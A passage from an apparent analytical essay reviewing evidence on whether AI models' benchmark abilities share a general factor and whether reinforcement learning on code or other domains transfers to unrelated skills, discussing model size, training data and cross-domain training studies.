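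Release date accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. Release date alone would make the two benchmarks correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept each model's distance above or below the line, which indicates how good the model was for its time. All ten correlations between these distances were positive, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance in the distances. By the formula for equal correlations, the average correlation fell from about 0.88 to 0.71. A straight line does not fully remove the effect of time if progress speeds up or slows down, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

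It isn't obvious that the upward trend in benchmark scores should be removed when assessing the correlation premise, because the premise is about what happens as designers improve their systems, and the trend shows what happened as they did. Over several years of rapid improvement, models got better at arithmetic, programming, general knowledge and graduate-level science together. By contrast, when American children's IQ scores rose during the twentieth century, their vocabulary hardly changed.

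Developers were trying to raise all these scores, which weakens this evidence. If one team works on mathematics and another on programming, both skills improve even when neither team's work helps the other's. The trend therefore shows that developers can raise many abilities at once, but not that raising design ability would raise the others.

### Whether reasoning models weakened the general factor

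Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The argument relies on separate analyses of models from four periods, using the same benchmarks without GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by the first component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
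| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is large, but the last group has only four models. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.43 from four models has a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 0.98. Unrelated scores can also produce a first component of this size. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period, the first component reached 64% about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with four models.

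The same table in the paper gives the second component of the last group a variance of 1.88. The total variance of four benchmarks is 4, so this would be 47% of the total, which is impossible if the first component has 64%. The paper leaves the last group out of its more careful significance tests because the group is too small. Krakauer tested seven data sets, and none had a second component larger than shuffled scores often produce.

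The fall between the second and third periods is better supported. With GPQA Diamond included, the figure fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this to developers specialising in different ways. Another possibility is that the benchmarks had become too easy. When most models score close to the maximum, the differences between their scores are small and partly due to chance, which lowers the correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely correlated as before.

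Krakauer also sees signs of trade-offs between abilities, but the calculation produces these signs by itself, whether or not the abilities compete. When Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. The component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five equally variable benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to be −1/4.

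The individual correlations are more informative than their average. After the subtraction, scores in competition mathematics still correlated at 0.59 with scores in graduate-level science, and scores in writing short programs correlated at 0.53 with scores in school arithmetic. So there are some signs of group factors in models, as there are in people.

### Model size as a common cause

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, although the factor rose much more steeply with size below about 10 billion parameters than above.

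In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor reflects little more than model size. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 short tasks, such as counting objects, recognising sarcasm and tracking objects that people swap. Size accounted for 47% of the differences between models' scores on the largest factor. When Kearns used a statistical model in which size affects abilities directly, three substantial factors replaced the dominant one.

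Size can't fully explain these correlations, though. Even for the task that depended on it most, size accounted for only 52% of the variance. If size were all that tasks had in common, two tasks that depended on it that strongly would correlate at about 0.52, but the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average was still 0.48. Something else must also make models good or bad at many tasks at once, and the amount and quality of training data are likely candidates.

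*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks to study which abilities grow with model size, separating a general factor from a factor specific to each benchmark. On the paper's scale, a tenfold increase in size went with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor and 0.52 in the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The other five specific factors hardly changed (−0.08 to 0.13), so larger models did better on those five benchmarks almost entirely because their general factor was higher.

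The effect of model size supports the correlation premise, in one way, more strongly than anything in the human data. Psychologists have searched for a century for a single property that they could raise to improve all mental abilities. Model size fits that description fairly well, and AI developers choose it. Increasing size also has no obvious point at which it stops helping, whereas extra iodine helps only until a deficiency is corrected. If machines improve their successors mainly by making them larger, design ability and many target capacities should rise together, although perhaps more and more slowly.

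The correlation is weaker evidence if machines improve their successors without making them larger. Better practice at programming, for example, could raise design ability at the same size, and the part of the correlation that comes from size would then be irrelevant. In a possible example from Hardy and colleagues, models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the specific factor for that skill (by 1.82) but lower on the one for a benchmark of reasoning about stories, such as murder mysteries (by 1.03). They also scored slightly lower on the general factor. These are comparisons between different models, so something other than the tuning may be responsible.

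Kearns's three factors also began to rise at different model sizes. Simple counting and parsing improved first, then tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and finally tasks that require tracking several steps. Tests of small models alone would have shown little correlation between size and performance on the last group, even though the two are correlated over a wider range of sizes.

### Developers and training data

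Most language models have learned from largely the same internet text, much as people can share an upbringing. A model's developer also influences many of its abilities at once. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, who contributed a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, while its architecture accounted for only 4%. The researchers attribute the difference to factors the leaderboard doesn't record, such as the choice of training data and methods, so some developers are apparently better than others at making good models.

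This bears on Chalmers's alternative version of the premise, in which better designers need not have a target capacity themselves but can create systems that have it. AI companies are designers, and those whose models lead in coding usually have models that are strong in science and mathematics too. This supports the alternative version only modestly, because the leading companies also have the most money and can afford to work on everything, and because Claudiness suggests that their models differ according to their priorities.

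Developers also know which benchmarks the public will look at. Google's announcement of its Gemini 3 model included results on nineteen. A company that prepares its models for all the well-known benchmarks will raise all the scores, producing correlations that may not extend to other tasks. Some models were also trained on benchmark questions. To find out how far the general factor extends, Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the data contained.

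### Coding as a stand-in for design ability

No benchmark measures all of design ability. Coding benchmarks come closest, because AI systems are software. In Krakauer's data, with the time trend removed, HumanEval scores correlated at 0.90 with school arithmetic and at 0.76 to 0.79 with the exams in MMLU. These correlations are higher than nearly all the human correlations between programming and other abilities, but they come from only 19 models.

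The correlations also depend on the choice of benchmarks and models. The figures in Krakauer imply that HumanEval correlated at about 0.95 with the general factor from five benchmarks. Adding MMLU-Pro as a sixth reduced the sample to nine models and this correlation to about 0.4. HumanEval and MMLU-Pro correlated at just 0.04. Krakauer suggests that newer models leave routine programming to tools. Range restriction is a simpler explanation, since the models with MMLU-Pro scores are mostly recent and nearly all good at HumanEval, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

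Epoch AI's analysis includes harder coding tasks. The table shows the weights of some of the benchmarks in the first component. Benchmarks with similar weights contribute about equally to general capability.

| Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 0.30 |
| Aider polyglot | Solve exercises in several programming languages | 0.29 |
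| SimpleBench | Answer everyday trick questions | 0.27 |
| Balrog | Play games | 0.27 |
| WeirdML | Write programs that learn from unusual data | 0.26 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 0.23 |
| GSO-Bench | Make existing software run faster | 0.22 |

WeirdML is the closest of these benchmarks to a test of design ability, since it requires a model to build small machine-learning systems. Its weight is almost the same as the weights of the benchmarks for playing games and answering trick questions, which have little to do with machine learning. This supports the correlation premise, at least for target capacities that a benchmark can test.

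The correlation is weaker for long tasks that a model carries out independently, which resemble an AI researcher's work more than short exercises do. Several benchmarks of such tasks have high weights on Claudiness, while the hardest mathematics benchmark has a negative one. Among people, mathematics is one of the abilities most closely related to programming. If a company can produce models that lead at independent coding but are unexceptional at advanced mathematics, capacities further from design could lag much more. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics alongside its general index.

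### Abilities outside the usual benchmarks

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests from human neuropsychology, which developers are less likely to have prepared their models for. One was a form of Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles that predicted beginners' success at programming in Prat and colleagues' study. The models' scores on a version with pictures had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average performance on eleven standard benchmarks. Because there were only ten models, the 95% confidence interval is very wide, from −0.57 to 0.68.

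The average score on all three tests did correlate strongly with the standard benchmarks, at 0.86, so the general factor extends at least some way beyond those benchmarks. Vision seems to be the main obstacle for the models. Across the three tests, they did better with text than with pictures, while people found the text version of the matrices harder. The same puzzle can therefore require different abilities from a person and a model, and a test that indicates general ability well in one may not do so in the other.

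*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles intended to measure intelligence, with their rankings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models that did better on the puzzles were not consistently more popular. Dhar and colleagues conclude that a model's broad ability need not come from an underlying intelligence, since training on many related tasks can also produce it. This resembles Epoch AI's contingent explanation. But popularity is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because voters may prefer an answer for its tone or length.

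## Training AI models on one skill and testing them on others

Researchers can train an AI model on a single kind of task and measure what else changes. In some ways this is a better experiment than a human training study. The untrained version of the model is an ideal control because it started out identical, and its scores aren't affected by expectations of improvement or memory of the first test. The experiment also avoids the main weakness of correlations across models, which is that they can arise because developers worked on each ability separately.

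Researchers usually train a model on one skill with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. If all the problems are about programming, training improves the skill closest to design ability, and any gain in mathematics or law is transfer from programming.

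### Transfer between domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each run used 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, questions about tables, and "simulation", which mostly means predicting what a program will output without running it. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training on other domains, but those in logic, simulation and tables barely rose unless the model had trained on that domain. Even training on code did little to improve simulation scores, although both domains involve programs.

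Training on other domains raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones. The researchers also reported results from the point in each run where the average score over 13 tests was highest. This favours versions of the model with broad gains, so the study may overstate transfer. In a further experiment, they trained the smaller model either on all their mathematics problems or mainly on the harder ones. The version trained mainly on harder problems scored 3 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics but 9 points lower on HumanEval's short programming exercises.

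Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, found more transfer in a model with 3 billion parameters. Training on algorithmic tasks, such as searching and following procedures, raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. The paper reports these gains as 29.1% and 22.3%, which are percentage points. The algebra score more than doubled, and the geometry score rose 28-fold, mainly because it started near zero. Of the paper's 16 transfer results, 13 are gains and three are small falls, two of them on ARC's abstract puzzles.

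Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
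| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training models on logic raised their mathematics scores almost as much as training them on mathematics did, but training on mathematics raised their logic scores by only 9 points, compared with 77 for training on logic. A correlation between the two skills could not show this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

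The order of training also mattered. A model trained on science scored 38% on the science test, but 25% after further training on mathematics. If machines train their successors in stages, a final stage devoted to design could undo some of the earlier gains. The four domains did not include code, so the experiment has no direct result for programming.

### Training on code

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,000 programming problems. Before this training, the base version had only learned to predict text, while the instruction-tuned version had also learned to follow requests. The table shows scores before and after the training.

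| Test | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 56.4 → 50.8 | 69.0 → 72.0 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 10.0 → 6.7 | 13.3 → 16.7 |
| Making a target number from given numbers | 1.1 → 0.0 | 24.4 → 22.6 |
| Working out who is lying | 17.9 → 13.9 | 10.1 → 17.6 |
| Logic grid puzzles | 0.3 → 31.2 | 31.5 → 32.1 |

The instruction-tuned version improved on four of the five tests and the base version on only one. Some of these changes are tiny, such as those on AIME, where each version's score changed by one question out of 30. Others may have little to do with reasoning. Li and colleagues found that code training made the base version's answers rigid in format, and the marking program often could not extract an answer from them. The base version's large gain on grid puzzles, which brought it almost exactly to the instruction-tuned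 version's starting score, may also come from learning how to present an answer.

Training on mathematics often lowered coding scores. After training on general mathematics problems, the average score on two coding tests fell from 67 to 61 in the base version and from 73 to 66 in the instruction-tuned version. The base version's score rose 12 points on one test and fell 26 on the other, so the two tests hardly measure a single coding skill. Skill in one programming language doesn't reliably carry over to another either. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in one language brought limited gains in another, and sometimes losses.

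Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested transfer to law, medicine and finance, which are closer to the capacities people care about. They compared 18 publicly available models with the earlier versions that developers had trained them from. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the domains they were trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Four models, whose scores elsewhere changed by more than 20 points, account for most of that loss. Without them, the average change is −0.3 points, about as close to zero as the far transfer from brain training in people.

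The results behind this average differed clearly by domain, though. Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics, but models trained on code, mathematics or both lost 0.3 points on the knowledge-heavy tests. These models differed in many ways besides their training domain, so Hu and colleagues also trained copies of one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The copy trained on code became significantly worse at the knowledge-heavy tests. Training on mathematics helped with code more, and more consistently, than training on code helped with mathematics.

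Longer training did not help transfer. During Hu and colleagues' mathematics run, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere widened and then levelled off. Among the public models, larger size also increased gains inside the training domain more than gains outside it.

### Skills the model already had

Cheng, Hao and colleagues explain their results the same way Yang and colleagues do. During pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text that contains a lot of mathematics, code and science but few logic grids. Reinforcement learning on almost anything might therefore bring out mathematical skill the model already has, while it must learn to solve grid puzzles from scratch.

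Some of the abilities that training brings out are very basic. Yang and colleagues tested their model's science ability on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing should score 25%. Mathematics training raised the model's score from about 10% to 20%, which is still worse than guessing. A model could make such a gain just by learning to finish its reasoning and state an answer, without knowing any more science.

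Cheng, Hao and colleagues review experiments in which Qwen models improved substantially at mathematics even when researchers rewarded answers at random or rewarded wrong ones. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, and they worked much less well on other families of models. The difference is a reason for caution about this whole literature, because so much of it relies on Qwen. In the *Reasoning Gym* experiments, training on generated mathematics problems raised a Qwen model's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points but a similar-sized Llama model's by only 1.1.

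Researchers can also look for hidden skills by giving the untrained model many attempts at each problem. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning can make correct answers more frequent while narrowing the set of problems a model ever solves. Cheng, Hao and colleagues similarly found that the untrained version of their smaller model caught up with the trained version on AIME after 64 attempts. But their larger trained model kept its lead on AIME, and both trained models kept theirs on grid puzzles.

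*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that after training, a model could solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times, and concludes that the training creates new ability. This is suggestive, but a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed a model's answers but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

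*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods a model used before and after mathematics training. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method missing from the untrained model's 16 answers, although some of those methods would probably have appeared in a larger sample.

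They propose that training mostly changes how often a model uses each method it knows. Suppose a model approaches a medical question by method A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and mathematics training favours A and B. In the simplest version of their theory, the model drops C and keeps A and B in their old proportions, so it uses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. The success rate rises from 50% to 62.5% if only A leads to the right diagnosis, but falls from 20% to zero if only C does. This could explain why the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model moved in opposite directions on many other tests after both trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems.

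Whether training creates ability probably depends on what the model can already do, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues. In its experiments on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning helped only models that already produced complete solutions occasionally. Models that could perform every step but never combined the steps correctly did not improve until they were trained on examples of how to combine them.

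If training a model on one skill improves its other skills mostly by helping it use what it already knows, this transfer supports the correlation premise less than it first appears to. Training a machine to design could make it better at medicine, but only until it used everything it had already learned about medicine. Loose tracking requires medical skill to rise without limit as design ability does, so the machine would have to keep learning medicine from somewhere else.

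### Code in pretraining

Code might still help to build other abilities during pretraining. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) summarises several earlier studies that found that adding code to the training text improved reasoning in general. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, either with standalone programs or with more of everything else in their place. Models trained with the programs were much better at programming, but their mathematics scores were 14% lower on average. Most of the loss was in difficult mathematics, and scores on school arithmetic were almost the same.

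Zhao and colleagues kept text that mixes code with explanations in both collections. They think such text accounts for much of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to code, partly because those studies counted web page markup as code. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Training a small model to imitate raw solutions to programming contests lowered its mathematics score by 22 points and its general reasoning score by 17. When the researchers instead embedded the algorithms in stories and used reinforcement learning, the two scores rose by about 5 and 4 points. The training method changed along with the text, so the stories may not account for all of the improvement.

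The losses in Zhao and colleagues' experiment occurred because the total amount of text was fixed, so each page of code displaced a page of something else. A developer with more computing power could add the code and keep everything else. But machines competing to build better designers would also have limited resources and might make the same trade.

Training on code has uneven effects outside mathematics. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared text collections with 25%, 35% and 45% code, and found that more code was associated with worse reasoning about the physical world but better scores on some tests of scientific and social reasoning.

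### Larger models

The models in most of these reinforcement learning experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest systems of 2026. Small models may have fewer hidden skills to bring out, or less room to learn one thing without losing another. Several studies from the second half of 2026 use larger models, but they mostly test abilities close to the ones trained.

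| Model | Parameters | Trained on | Tested on | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 1 trillion | Coding tasks | Six other coding and command-line benchmarks | +4.7 to +20.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 billion | Coding tasks | SWE-bench Verified | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 billion | Questions about documents | Office automation | +8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion | Office tasks | Repairing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | +5.8 |

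All four results come from Surge AI, a company that sells training data and so benefits from finding that its data are widely useful. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi on 1,700 tasks. The largest gain, 20 points, came from solving five tasks out of 20 instead of one. On one benchmark, the untrained model's failures were mostly near misses, with the typical failed program passing 86% of the tests for the new feature. On the newly solved tasks they examined, the trained model was more thorough in meeting every requirement and checking its work. They conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" and not new knowledge.

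Such habits could be useful far beyond programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the Qwen model on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. The model still became better at repairing software, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 38% to 73%. The companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), suggests that the model had learned to use its existing knowledge more reliably. This was a single training run, and the model was first trained to imitate a stronger one, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement. The result also shows office work improving a design-related skill, whereas the correlation premise requires evidence that training in design improves other skills.

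The Nemotron experiments come closer to testing the reverse, but *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests the code-trained version only on coding. That version gained 5 to 6 points on two of the coding tests and nothing on SWE-bench Verified, which also consists of repairing real software.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that a model's scores for mathematics and following instructions fell by 0.2 and 0.5 points after it was trained as a coding agent. This is a weak test of transfer, because those scores were already 88% and 96%, and the training raised the model's scores on agent tasks by only about 2 points. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) similarly reports that scores for code editing, mathematics and reasoning about long documents stayed stable or improved modestly after reinforcement learning on application-focused tasks.

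Transfer was much stronger in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), where a model with 35 billion parameters learned to predict how a computer would respond to commands. Training on command-line sessions alone improved those predictions by 14 points and predictions about search engines by 12. But both are versions of one task, predicting what software will do next.

### Judgement, wisdom and other abilities that are hard to mark

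Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers, so most of these experiments use problems with a definite solution. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares such problems with open-ended requests. Models trained on open-ended requests, and scored by another model that predicts which answers people prefer, improved at mathematics nearly as much as models trained on mathematics. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, because models trained with an answer checker soon stopped improving at open-ended requests. This counts against the premise that design ability correlates with other capacities, since programs are among the easiest things to check automatically and advice and leadership are among the hardest.

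In one of the Nemotron experiments, the version trained on documents completed more office tasks, but the share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule rose from 35% to 40%. Another version, trained on tasks where a forbidden change removed the whole reward, also completed more tasks, and its share of tasks with a broken rule fell from 37% to 33%.

None of these experiments measured wisdom, leadership or happiness. Researchers could give a model the Berlin group's problems about difficult decisions before and after training it on code. Raters could then judge the answers without knowing which version wrote each one. As with people, this would test only the advice a model gives, not how wisely it acts.
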